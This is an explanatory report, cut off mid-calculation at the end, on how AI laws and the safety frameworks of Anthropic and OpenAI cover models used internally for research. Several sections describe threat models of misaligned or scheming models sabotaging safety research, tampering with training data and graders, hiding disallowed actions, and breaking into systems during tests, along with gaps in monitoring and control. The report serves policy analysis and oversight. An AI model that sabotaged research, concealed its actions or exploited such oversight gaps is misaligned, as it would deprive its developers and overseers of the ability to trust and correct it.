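# Which AI governance frameworks and voluntary safety commitments cover models used for internal research and development

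## What internal use of AI models is, and why rules tied to release can miss it

Staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and similar companies use new AI models to write code, run experiments and produce training data for weeks or months before customers can try them, and some models never reach customers. Internal deployment means making a model available for real work only inside the company that built it. External deployment, or release, means giving customers, partners or the public access. The distinction matters most for frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time, because companies increasingly use them to help build the next ones.

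Governments and companies have written laws, voluntary commitments, and safety frameworks for AI models. In a safety framework, a company publishes which capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. Many of these rules borrow from product regulation, where duties begin when a product enters the market. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, compared four sets of American and European rules and found that starting duties at market entry leaves models used internally partly or wholly uncovered.

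It is not always clear what counts as internal use. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the think tank IAPS, also includes employee-only versions of an already public model if they have extra abilities, wider access or fewer filters. On that view, a company can release a model and still have an internal deployment of it to account for.

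### From training to release

A model can go through four stages. In training, the company computes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, first from a very large body of data and then through further rounds that shape how it responds to requests. Engineers save checkpoints along the way, each of which is a usable model. In testing, staff and sometimes outside evaluators measure what the model can do and how it behaves. Internal use begins when employees or other software rely on the model for work. The last stage is release, which a model may never reach.

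In practice the stages overlap. The best documented case is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. According to the *System Card* (2026) released with the announcement, early signs in training pointed to very strong capabilities. Anthropic was worried enough to hold a 24-hour review of the model's alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developer intends) before opening an early version to wide internal use. The review was meant to ensure that the model would not damage internal infrastructure. It was Anthropic's first such review, which implies that earlier Claude models went into wide internal use without one.

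An early version of the model was reviewed for one day before the company began using it internally, and much of the stronger evidence came later. Most of the evaluations in the system card were run on the final snapshot, so they postdate the start of internal use. Anthropic also acknowledges that it found oversights late in the process that had put it at risk of underestimating what its models could do.

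Internal use of Mythos Preview began on a specific date. But Kwon and Casper point out that a model can gradually go from an experiment to something staff depend on, gaining users and permissions, without any single moment that anyone would call deployment.

### How internal versions differ from released ones

The table condenses the comparison in Kwon and Casper.

| | Released version | Internal version |
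|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Training to refuse harmful requests, content filters, usage restrictions | Fewer safeguards; sometimes a "helpful-only" version, built to comply with any request |
| Access | Metered and logged, through a fixed interface | Staff can change instructions, behavioral guidelines and tool connections; models can call other models |
| Work | Customers' tasks, with little reach into sensitive data | AI research, business strategy, analysis of detailed user data |
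| Change over time | Stable versions, because customers need compatibility | Continuous fine-tuning, new tools, several variants from one model |
| Outside view | User reports, independent researchers, press, competitors | Whatever the company discloses |

Access probably matters most. Unlike a customer's chatbot, which cannot run code on the company's servers, an internal research system may be able to read the company's private code, write to its experimental code and launch training runs, which would let it alter the process that produces its successors. Kwon and Casper quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on Claude's "very active role in designing the next Claude".

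Much of this comparison describes what companies *can* do internally, and nobody outside has counted how often they do it. For example, Kwon and Casper write that companies often use helpful-only versions for research and development, citing a joint safety-testing exercise by OpenAI and Anthropic. In the Mythos Preview system card, the helpful-only version also appears in tests of biological risk. The public evidence for the use of unfiltered models is therefore better for safety testing than for everyday work. There is stronger evidence that internal models get broad access and do a great deal of research.

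### What can go wrong

Research may move too fast for the people who are supposed to check it. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to company figures quoted in *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026). Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, wrote in September that having the company's Astra model before the public did had moved some plans forward by six months. Neither number measures scientific progress, because agent-workdays measure labor and Sottiaux was describing plans for products. But human attention does not grow with the number of agents, and Delaney and colleagues expect automated research to strain it.

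A misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, could sabotage that developer's work. Anthropic's risk update on Mythos Preview describes the threat as a model using its access to tamper with an organization's systems or decisions, for instance by altering the results of safety research. According to Delaney and colleagues, tampering would do the most harm in synthetic training data, the tests that models must pass, and the automated graders used in training. Damage there carries over into the next model and can compound before anyone notices. Anthropic has seen rare cases of its models taking clearly disallowed actions, and still rarer ones in which a model seemed to hide them. In April it rated the risk from misalignment as very low. By August it had raised the estimate to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks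 rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic had by then disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests, as it recounts in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

Insiders could misuse a model. Companies accept looser safeguards for internal models partly because they know who the users are. But an employee with the right permissions can redirect an internal system toward harmful ends by rewriting its instructions, either on purpose or through a careless prompt. Delaney and colleagues worry about employees who use a powerful unfiltered model for cyberattacks or biological weapons, perhaps with a foreign government or criminal group. They base this concern on capability and access more than on known cases. They also see insider threats as a gap in what companies currently report.

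Someone who stole a model's weights could strip out its safety training, run it at scale or use it for their own AI research, all outside the developer's control. Kwon and Casper argue that internal models are especially attractive targets, since they may be more capable than any model on sale, and that competition discourages slow and expensive protections, such as development environments cut off from the internet. Delaney and colleagues raise a fair objection in a footnote, that an outside hacker would probably find an internal model no easier to steal than a public one, and perhaps harder. Internal deployment does change how valuable the stolen model would be and how many insiders can get access to it before the public knows it exists.

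### How long models stay inside

Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally on February 24, 2026, and announced it six weeks later, on April 7. Even then, it gave access only to partner organizations for defensive cybersecurity work. Delaney and colleagues describe the period of internal use as "at least six weeks".

AI companies kept older models internal for longer before releasing them. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launch. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, counts about seven months from the end of GPT-4's initial training in its post *How useful is the information you get*, and says OpenAI kept its reasoning model o1 secret for ten months. For GPT-5, the only firm figure is that an outside evaluator had access for the three weeks before release, and internal testing may well have started sooner. These figures measure different intervals,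 so they can't be read as a trend. But Redwood Research and Delaney and colleagues both judge that the gap had shortened, and Redwood Research attributes this mainly to competition, because a company that holds back a finished model loses ground to rivals.

In August 2026 Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. The same article described a model that Anthropic calls only "Model 2", which staff were using "heavily" for coding, agent work and data generation, and which the company had no plans to release. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) quotes passages from the company's risk report that describe Model 2 as "somewhat more capable" than Mythos 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, and as a smaller step up than Mythos Preview had been. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions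 with no intention of releasing them. A review that starts at release would never have covered Model 2, and the public knows of it because Anthropic chose to describe it in a risk report.

Some people who work near the withheld models are worried about them. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported in November that more than two dozen sources said the gap between AI's power and human control of it was widening dangerously fast.

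### Where rules that start at release fall short

Kwon and Casper sort the problem into three gaps: unclear scope, one-time assessment of systems that keep changing, and regulators who cannot see inside.

Whether a law covers internal use often depends on how it defines "deploy". The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced by two US senators in September 2025, would require every covered developer to hand over code and model weights on request. But it defines deployment as giving access outside the developer's custody, so its ban on non-compliant deployment would not apply to a model used only internally. The California and New York laws do cover internal use, and call for a company to review its safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company. Neither law defines "extensively", which could plausibly refer to hours of use, number of agents or dependence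 on the output.

An assessment of an internal model can soon be out of date because the model keeps changing. Suppose, in Kwon and Casper's example, that a company assesses a system in January and spends February fine-tuning it daily, connecting new tools and changing how staff use it. By March its abilities may be substantially different, even though no single change was large enough to count under the company's own criteria. One assessed model can also split into several variants that develop differently. Released products change too, but more slowly, because customers depend on stable versions. In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, concluded from practice that periodic assessment of a whole company looks much more promising for misalignment risk than assessing one model at its public release.

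Regulators' lack of visibility into internal models is harder to fix because the problem is circular. A regulator must establish that the law covers a model before it can demand information about it, but it needs that same information (training compute, capabilities, uses) to establish coverage. Regulators can learn about a released model from user complaints, independent tests and press coverage. For an internal model, they depend on disclosure, an incident serious enough to report, or an employee willing to speak. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site, and with drug trials, where companies file their protocols before testing starts. Companies can agree to give outsiders access, as they did for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), but voluntary access does not amount to oversight.

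Lawmakers still had reasons to start regulating at release. Release has a public date and exposes people outside the company to the product, and rules that start there spare ordinary research from paperwork. Internal use is harder to delimit, because a model that helps build its successor is doing operational work and research at once. Kwon and Casper grant that a broad rule could burden legitimate experiments and that companies have real trade secrets to protect. They don't recommend a particular fix, but they object that lawmakers seem to have carried the gap over from rules for other products rather than chosen it deliberately.

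Apollo Research, an organization that studies deceptive behavior in AI systems, made a more urgent version of the case earlier. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) starts from the observation that the most advanced systems exist first inside the companies that build them. It argues that the most profitable use of such a system is to automate the work of AI researchers, the companies' scarcest labor. The first company to do this builds better systems sooner and pulls further ahead, and it then has reason to see release as helping its competitors. Companies may therefore release less, and the strongest models may only ever be used internally.

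On this account, two dangers follow. The first is loss of control, in which a company unknowingly hands its research to a "scheming" system, one that covertly pursues its own goals, and the system gathers access and resources as it works. The second is that a company whose AI research accelerates without outsiders seeing it could accumulate enough power to disrupt democratic institutions before governments notice, even if its models are not misaligned.

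The argument has held up in part. Companies do now keep strong models internal, and Sottiaux called Astra "probably our biggest competitive advantage" for as long as the public could not use it, which is the incentive that Stix and colleagues described. But Anthropic gives different reasons, saying that it held back Mythos Preview because of what attackers could do with it and describing Model 2 as ordinary experimentation. Redwood Research observed that competition has also pushed companies toward release.

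Stix and colleagues were more hopeful about the law than Kwon and Casper. They examined over 20 passed and proposed legal texts and found that in most of them, "deploy" could be read to cover internal use. They wrote in April 2025, before California and New York adopted laws that define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party.

### An example model and four questions

Whether a rule covers internal models depends on details that are easier to see in a hypothetical case. A US company with $20 billion in annual revenue and staff in the European Union trains a model with 8 × 10^25 arithmetic operations. It runs the model for ten weeks as thousands of autonomous agents that do AI research, and never releases it.

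Each detail bears on some rule. The training compute falls just short of 10^26 operations, the threshold that Delaney and colleagues give for California's law. The revenue is too large for any small-developer exemption to apply. The European staff matter because Kwon and Casper read the EU's AI Act as covering systems that a company puts into service there for its own use. Running thousands of agents should count as extensive use under any sensible reading of "extensive". Ten weeks is longer than Mythos Preview's six but shorter than three months, the default interval for reports on internal use in California and New York, so the model's entire period of use could fall between two reports.

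Four questions bring out what a given law, framework or commitment does about this example model:

1. Is the model in scope? The answer may turn on compute, on revenue, on location or on what "deploy" means.
2. What triggers a review? A model can be in scope and still escape if the only trigger is a release that never happens.
3. What must the company then do? The duty could be anything from a paragraph in a periodic summary to stronger safeguards or a halt.
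4. Who sees the result? It may be the company's own staff, a regulator in confidence, an outside evaluator or the public.

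## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and its reports on internal models

Anthropic first published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and has rewritten it twice since. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8, and Anthropic's policy page, last updated on December 2, 2026, lists it as the current version.

The policy is voluntary and concerns only catastrophic risks, such as existential threats or a fundamental destabilization of global systems. Anthropic handles its duties under statutes like California's in separate documents. The policy covers more of the company's internal work than rules that start at release, because Anthropic has promised to publish Risk Reports that can include models nobody outside the company has used.

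### Which internal models a report must cover

A Risk Report covers every model that Anthropic has released. It covers an internal model only if Anthropic has determined, by the time it publishes the report, that the model could pose risks from high-stakes misalignment or automated research that "significantly exceed" those posed by models in an earlier Risk Report.

High-stakes misalignment here refers to cases where people rely heavily on an AI system and give it wide access to sensitive assets. The system must also be capable enough of independent action and concealment that it could plausibly commit sabotage that irreversibly raises the odds of a later catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to apply, for now, mainly to systems used extensively inside AI companies.

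Anthropic can decide which internal models to include in its reports, except that it must include any that it is "deploying for large-scale, fully autonomous research". The policy doesn't define that phrase. Deploying thousands of agents that choose and run their own experiments would surely qualify, but if staff assign each task and approve each result, Anthropic could argue that the research is not "fully" autonomous.

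The test also misses some dangerous models. The policy's thresholds for help with chemical and biological weapons don't affect whether an internal model is in scope. Anthropic would have to report on an unfiltered internal model that could help an employee build such a weapon only if the model also stood out on misalignment or research automation. Cyberattacks are not among the core threats, which Zvi Mowshowitz finds odd "even now". The bar for coverage also rises with each report. Once Anthropic has reported on one strong model, it doesn't have to cover a new variant that is about equally risky unless the variant does large-scale autonomous research.

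### When the clocks start

Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes the company's models as of a coverage date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. Version 3.4 of the policy introduced that allowance in July. The next report, published on August 14, used the full 30 days, with a coverage date of July 15.

Between reports, Anthropic must also publish an analysis of an internal model within 30 days of determining that the model could pose misalignment or research risks well beyond those of every model it has publicly analyzed. The deadline therefore depends on when Anthropic makes that determination. Suppose the company in the running example had adopted this policy, had published a Risk Report on the same day as Anthropic's, and began using its model on September 1.

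| Date | Event | What is due |
|---|---|---|
| August 14, 2026 | The company publishes a Risk Report with a coverage date of July 15 | Next report in three to six months |
| September 1 | Agents running on the new model start AI research | Nothing yet |
| October 1 | The model has been in use for 30 days | Still nothing |
| October 20 | The company determines that the model's risks significantly exceed earlier ones | The 30 days begin |
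| November 10 | The ten weeks of use end | Nothing |
| November 19 | 30 days have passed since the determination | Analysis of the model |
| February 14, 2027 | Six months have passed since the last report | Next Risk Report, at the latest |

In this sequence, the public reads about the model nine days after the company has stopped using it. An earlier determination would bring that date forward, but Anthropic has set no deadline for making one, and the policy does not require the company to test a model before internal use begins. However, each Risk Report must review decisions to deploy qualifying models internally between reports, explain how the company made them, and consider whether they still seem reasonable.

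Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) devotes a section to the company's process for reviewing models before internal use. This gives the process some standing under the policy, because Anthropic has promised to keep its safeguards consistent with what a Risk Report describes, or to track and report any departure. But the company could drop the review without amending the policy, as long as it disclosed the change later.

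Anthropic used Mythos Preview only internally for six weeks, starting on the day version 3.0 of the policy took effect, and published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on the model at the end of that period. A 30-day deadline counted from first use would have passed 12 days earlier. The case is not evidence of a breach, because Anthropic reworded its rule on these separate analyses in May, but it illustrates how much the choice of starting point can matter. Only Anthropic's staff, and perhaps the outside firm it hires about once a year to check its procedural compliance, can know whether it makes its determinations promptly.

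Internal triggers matter more when Anthropic stops releasing models. On November 30, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The policy also requires a separate analysis when Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those it has analyzed. During a pause, no release can trigger that analysis, so the remaining trigger is the company's own determination about internal models.

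### The threshold for automated research

The policy's highest threshold covers AI systems that can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could disrupt international security. Anthropic currently tests for this capability only in AI research, and considers the threshold crossed in either of two situations.

In one, its models could fully substitute for all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which the policy defines as within a factor of five.

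The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has two conditions. First, Anthropic must observe or expect overall AI capabilities to improve at double both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen, over at least three generations of models, without significant help from AI. Second, it must be plausible that automated research, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend would probably lead to still greater acceleration.

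Doubling the rate means getting two years of progress in one. Anthropic gives an example. Suppose that in a normal year computing power grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together they give a ninefold "effective scaleup", because the two factors multiply:

3 × 3 = 9

A second year at the same rate multiplies the total by nine again, so a company progressing at double the rate would get both years' gains in twelve months:

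9 × 9 = 81

The threshold in this example is therefore 81x a year, not 18x. Anthropic stresses that doubling researchers' productivity is a different and lesser change, because doubling the input to research does not necessarily double progress. OpenAI's framework uses a fivefold speed-up.

Anthropic has revised the definition twice since February. In April it clarified that the definition refers to the pace of capabilities progress, not researchers' productivity. In July it settled a harder case, in which progress would have slowed by half if people had done all the work, but AI assistance kept it level. AI would then have doubled the pace relative to research without it, but with no visible acceleration. Under version 3.4, this does not cross the threshold. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might well continue unchanged, with AI offsetting whatever slows research down, whereas the threshold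 is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. This position is coherent, but it means AI could do a very large share of a company's research without crossing the threshold.

### What happens after the threshold

Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop using the model, but the company lists measures it plans to have in place. It will run ambitious projects to protect its systems from the best-resourced attackers. It will log all critical AI development work in one place and use AI to search the logs for security threats, suspicious conduct by people or models, and training data that conflicts with Claude's published constitution. It will also assess its models' alignment systematically, partly by examining their internal workings, and become better at finding ways around its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to do so.

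Anthropic had launched the security projects by April, and according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it completed the safeguard-testing goal on October 6, almost three months early. However, the roadmap's goals are public targets that the policy describes as "not hard commitments".

Anthropic also recommends a set of requirements for the whole industry that is more demanding than these plans. At this threshold, a developer should have a strong argument that nobody could cause a catastrophe by stealing the model, which would probably require security at about the fourth of the research institute RAND's five levels. Internal tools with fewer restrictions than products should not significantly increase the ability of any insider, up to the chief executive, to do catastrophic harm. The developer should also show that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own, while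 allowing for the possibility that the models have manipulated the evidence. These requirements are close to the right ones for an internal research model, but Anthropic says it cannot promise to meet them alone.

Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment under two conditions, both of which depend on competitors. If it has a model past the threshold, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise applies when rivals are close behind and at least one of them cannot make that argument, which is the situation that worries people most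 about a race. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but leaves that to its own judgment.

### Who approves, and when outsiders must look

Anthropic's experts draft each Risk Report and collect criticism from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment can go ahead. They send the report and their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees appoint some of the company's directors and have no financial stake in it. The decision needs explicit approval from the board and the Trust only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models make the danger unavoidable anyway.

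At least 200 employees receive the report without redactions, and staff with regular clearance see a lightly redacted version. The public version must note each redaction. These internal readers may be an effective check because they can report suspected violations anonymously, and the company has promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns publicly.

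External review is required only if a report covers a model past the research-automation threshold and its public version is significantly redacted, meaning it omits so much that readers could not meaningfully judge the conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can each declare a report significantly redacted. Since April, the Trust has also had the power to request a review at any time, but thezvi notes that it did not do so for the August report.

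When the full process does apply, its terms are fairly strong. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the Trust must approve them. They see everything except what the law or the company's legal rights require it to withhold, and they may publish any criticism that leaves out confidential details. But they receive the report up to a week after the board and the Trust do. By then the chief executive has already approved it, and an internal model may have been in use for months.

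### What version 2.2 required

Version 2.2, in force from May 2025 to February 2026, tied required safeguards to capability thresholds and committed Anthropic not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. Anthropic had to carry out a full assessment whenever a model's effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) had grown fourfold or six months of later improvements had accumulated. Neither trigger depended on release, and both were easier to date than a determination that risks "significantly exceed" earlier ones. The safeguards for dangerous models also required access controls and monitoring for internal use.

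The older policy had two thresholds for AI research. The lower one, AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate entry-level research work. Once a model crossed it, Anthropic had to make an affirmative case that identified the most pressing misalignment risks and explained how it had dealt with them. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that ruling it out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgment than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold. The nearest equivalent today is the ability to replace the entire research staff. The section on high-stakes misalignment now serves part of the old threshold's function and applies at a lower level of ability, but there Anthropic commits to describing the risk in its reports.

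Anthropic explains the rewrite as a response to a collective-action problem. The danger depends on what all developers do. If a careful company pauses to build safeguards while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", but considers it likely enough to prepare for. It therefore separated what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks all developers should do. It argues that the best way to enforce those shared measures would be through outside bodies with authority over all frontier developers.

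Critics answer that the earlier policy was valuable because it was unconditional. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that in the first version, Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic had always kept the right to revise the policy, and earlier versions warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers made no similar ones. That weakens the accusation of broken promises but doesn't fully answer it, because a commitment to stop at a danger point does little good if the company can withdraw it before its models get there.

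The new policy also produces a regular public account of the models Anthropic runs internally, which the old one did not. Mowshowitz had been skeptical of these Risk Reports, but after reading the August one he wrote that he had been wrong and that Anthropic was revealing a good deal it did not have to disclose. He still doubts the thresholds. If a model technically crossed one but seemed harmless, he expects that Anthropic, like any other frontier lab, would change the threshold or find another way to ignore it.

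### What Anthropic has reported about its internal models

The first of these reports, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), came in October 2025. It assessed the models that Anthropic had deployed that summer and found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic then promised a sabotage risk report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and published the one on Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Anthropic's first full *Risk Report* (2026) appeared the same month, and the first threat it covered was also sabotage.

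The August report is the first to deal at length with models that Anthropic did not plan to release. Besides Model 2, it covers Model 1, which is broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. In *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 吕 (2026) reports that Anthropic tested Model 2 on 449 real problems from its own research and engineering. Model 2 solved 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic estimates that a system able to replace its technical staff would score at least 85%. On a broader index of capabilities, Model 2 led Mythos 5 by only about 1.5 points, with a wide margin of error. thezvi equates that lead with about a month of progress, and suspects that Anthropic built the model for internal work and left out more general skills. If so, general benchmarks could understate the importance of an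 internal research model.

Anthropic argues that its models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that severe misalignment across many situations would very likely have come to light, and that monitoring and other controls would probably limit the harm from narrower misalignment. The August Risk Report claims that catastrophic harm is less likely to come from external use than from internal use. By the company's own assessment, then, more of this danger arises before release, when rules tied to release do not apply.

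Controls on internal use have failed in some cases. Anthropic disclosed that, in one instance, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring. 吕 describes another case, in which a setting meant only for internal use accidentally switched off filters on dangerous biological information for about 50,000 outside contractors. The error affected about 133 million exchanges between May 2025 and April 2026. The setting also switched off logging, so nobody noticed for almost a year. A later review found no evidence of misuse.

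On research automation, Anthropic concluded in August that its models had sped up its work but had not doubled the pace of progress. It was less confident of this than before, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The evidence was already thin in the February report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that models had maxed out most of the relevant tests and that Anthropic's conclusion rested primarily on a survey of 16 staff members.

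METR had much better access for the August report, including a private version and extensive internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's wider study estimated recent progress at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The central estimate is right at Anthropic's threshold, and the range extends well to both sides of it. The comparison may favor Anthropic, because the policy calls for a baseline without significant AI help, and AI was already giving researchers some help in the baseline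 period.

Readers cannot settle the matter themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence was open to several interpretations, and researchers on both sides were unsure how to weigh it.

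The disagreement matters in practice because Anthropic's answer determines whether external review is compulsory. So far the company has invited reviewers voluntarily, on varying terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, was based on the internal report alone, and Anthropic had the right to veto its publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The policy's compulsory process would not have allowed a veto. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access".

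### The example model under this policy

The example model would be in scope if its developer had adopted Anthropic's policy. The policy applies regardless of training compute, revenue or location. Thousands of agents doing AI research for ten weeks should meet the minimum of large-scale, fully autonomous research, unless the company argued that close human supervision meant the work was not fully autonomous.

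No review would be required before the agents started. The company would have to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that the model's risks significantly exceeded those it had already analyzed. If it made that determination after the sixth week, the analysis could come out after the model was no longer in use. If it never made that determination, the model would appear in the next Risk Report, either because it was still running on the coverage date or because the company had to look back on its decision to deploy it.

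The company would have to publish its test results, its safeguards, its estimate of the remaining risk and its reasons for thinking the benefits justified that risk. It would have to add a safeguard or stop the agents only if the model had crossed the research-automation threshold and one of the two conditions about competitors also held. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would approve the report. The board, the Trust and at least 200 employees would see it in full, and the public would get a redacted copy. An outside reviewer would be guaranteed to see the report only if the Trust asked for a review, or if the company itself concluded that the model had crossed the threshold and the public copy was too heavily redacted to judge.

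## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and its changes in 2026

Anthropic promises regular reports on its models, whereas OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines dangerous levels of capability and attaches safeguards to each. Some of those safeguards apply while a model is still internal. The framework is in its second version, dated April 15, 2025. Since August 2026 OpenAI has changed much about how it trains and uses internal models, but it has announced the changes in separate posts and does not appear to have published a third version.

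### The High and Critical levels

OpenAI limits the framework to "severe harm", which it defines as the death or serious injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. AI self-improvement is the ability to accelerate AI research, including research that makes the system itself more capable.

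Each category has two thresholds. A High model significantly increases a danger that already exists, while a Critical model creates a new kind of danger. OpenAI must generally have adequate safeguards before it deploys a High model, and security controls while it develops one. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

| Category | High: the model can… | What High requires for internal use | Critical: the model can… |
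|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Help people with basic training create known threats | Security controls. Safeguards against misuse apply only before external deployment | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | Security controls, plus safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal |
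| AI self-improvement | Help as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Security controls only | Fully automate AI research and development |

A Critical rating in any of the three categories means OpenAI halts further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

Self-improvement is the category that matters most for a model doing AI research, but it has the least demanding requirements at the High threshold. The security controls limit access to people who need it, log their access and bring in outside auditors, which protects the model against thieves and unauthorized insiders. They offer much less protection against a model that stays within its permissions and covertly undermines the research staff give it. OpenAI treats High as an early milestone, by which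 it should have made significant progress on the safety research, operations and security needed for Critical, but it does not require a review of that progress when a model reaches High.

In practice, the cybersecurity row may fill some of the gap. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had already assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, which preceded Astra, as High in that category. A model strong enough to do AI research on its own is likely to be at least as good at finding software flaws. Critics and OpenAI disagreed in February over whether the misalignment safeguards apply in that case.

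### What brings an internal model under review

The framework applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report already addresses the risks. A Safeguards Report describes how severe harm could occur, the protections against it and the remaining risk. OpenAI gives agentic systems that substantially advance the capability frontier, "including significant agents deployed only internally", as one example of a covered deployment. The company can also pick a checkpoint for review during development if it forecasts a severe risk before release.

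The words "significant" and "substantially" give OpenAI some discretion. A new internal model about as strong as one the company has already reviewed may not need its own review, unless staff use it in a way that makes the earlier report inapplicable. In ambiguous cases, the Safety Advisory Group, a group of leaders from across OpenAI, decides whether a model is in scope.

OpenAI reviews a covered model before deployment, which is earlier than under Anthropic's policy. Staff run automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group then decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs closer study, perhaps with outside experts. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also judges whether the safeguards are sufficient.

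The group only makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a designee appoints its members, makes the final decisions and can act without its participation. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review those decisions, and the board can reverse them. OpenAI employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, whereas at least 200 people at Anthropic receive a full report. OpenAI promises to publish its findings for "major deployments".

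Section 4.4 of the framework, "Increasing safeguards before internal use and further development", covers only models that have reached the Critical threshold or that OpenAI forecasts will reach it. These models need extra safeguards during development even if OpenAI never releases them, and the safeguards must hold against both malicious insiders and misaligned models. The section doesn't specify the safeguards. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it had no such model and expected to update the framework before it had one.

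For a High model used internally, that leaves the duties in the table and the general rule about safeguards before deployment. OpenAI probably did not intend the general rule to require full safeguards before any High model starts internal work, although its use of "deployed" for internal agents allows that reading. The biological row expressly reserves its misuse safeguards for external deployment, and the self-improvement row has no safeguards beyond security.

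OpenAI has also kept the option to lower its requirements if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer.

### The Critical threshold for self-improvement

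OpenAI defines Critical self-improvement by two criteria, either of which is sufficient. The first is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", which the company calls a leading indicator because it could appear before research visibly speeds up. The second, a lagging indicator, is a model that causes a generation of progress in one fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months.

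OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from its reasoning model o1 to o3, sped up to four weeks. That implies a 2024 pace of one generation in 20 weeks:

5 × 4 weeks = 20 weeks

The framework doesn't say how long "several months" is. If it means three months, or about 13 weeks, the company would complete roughly three generations before the condition was met:

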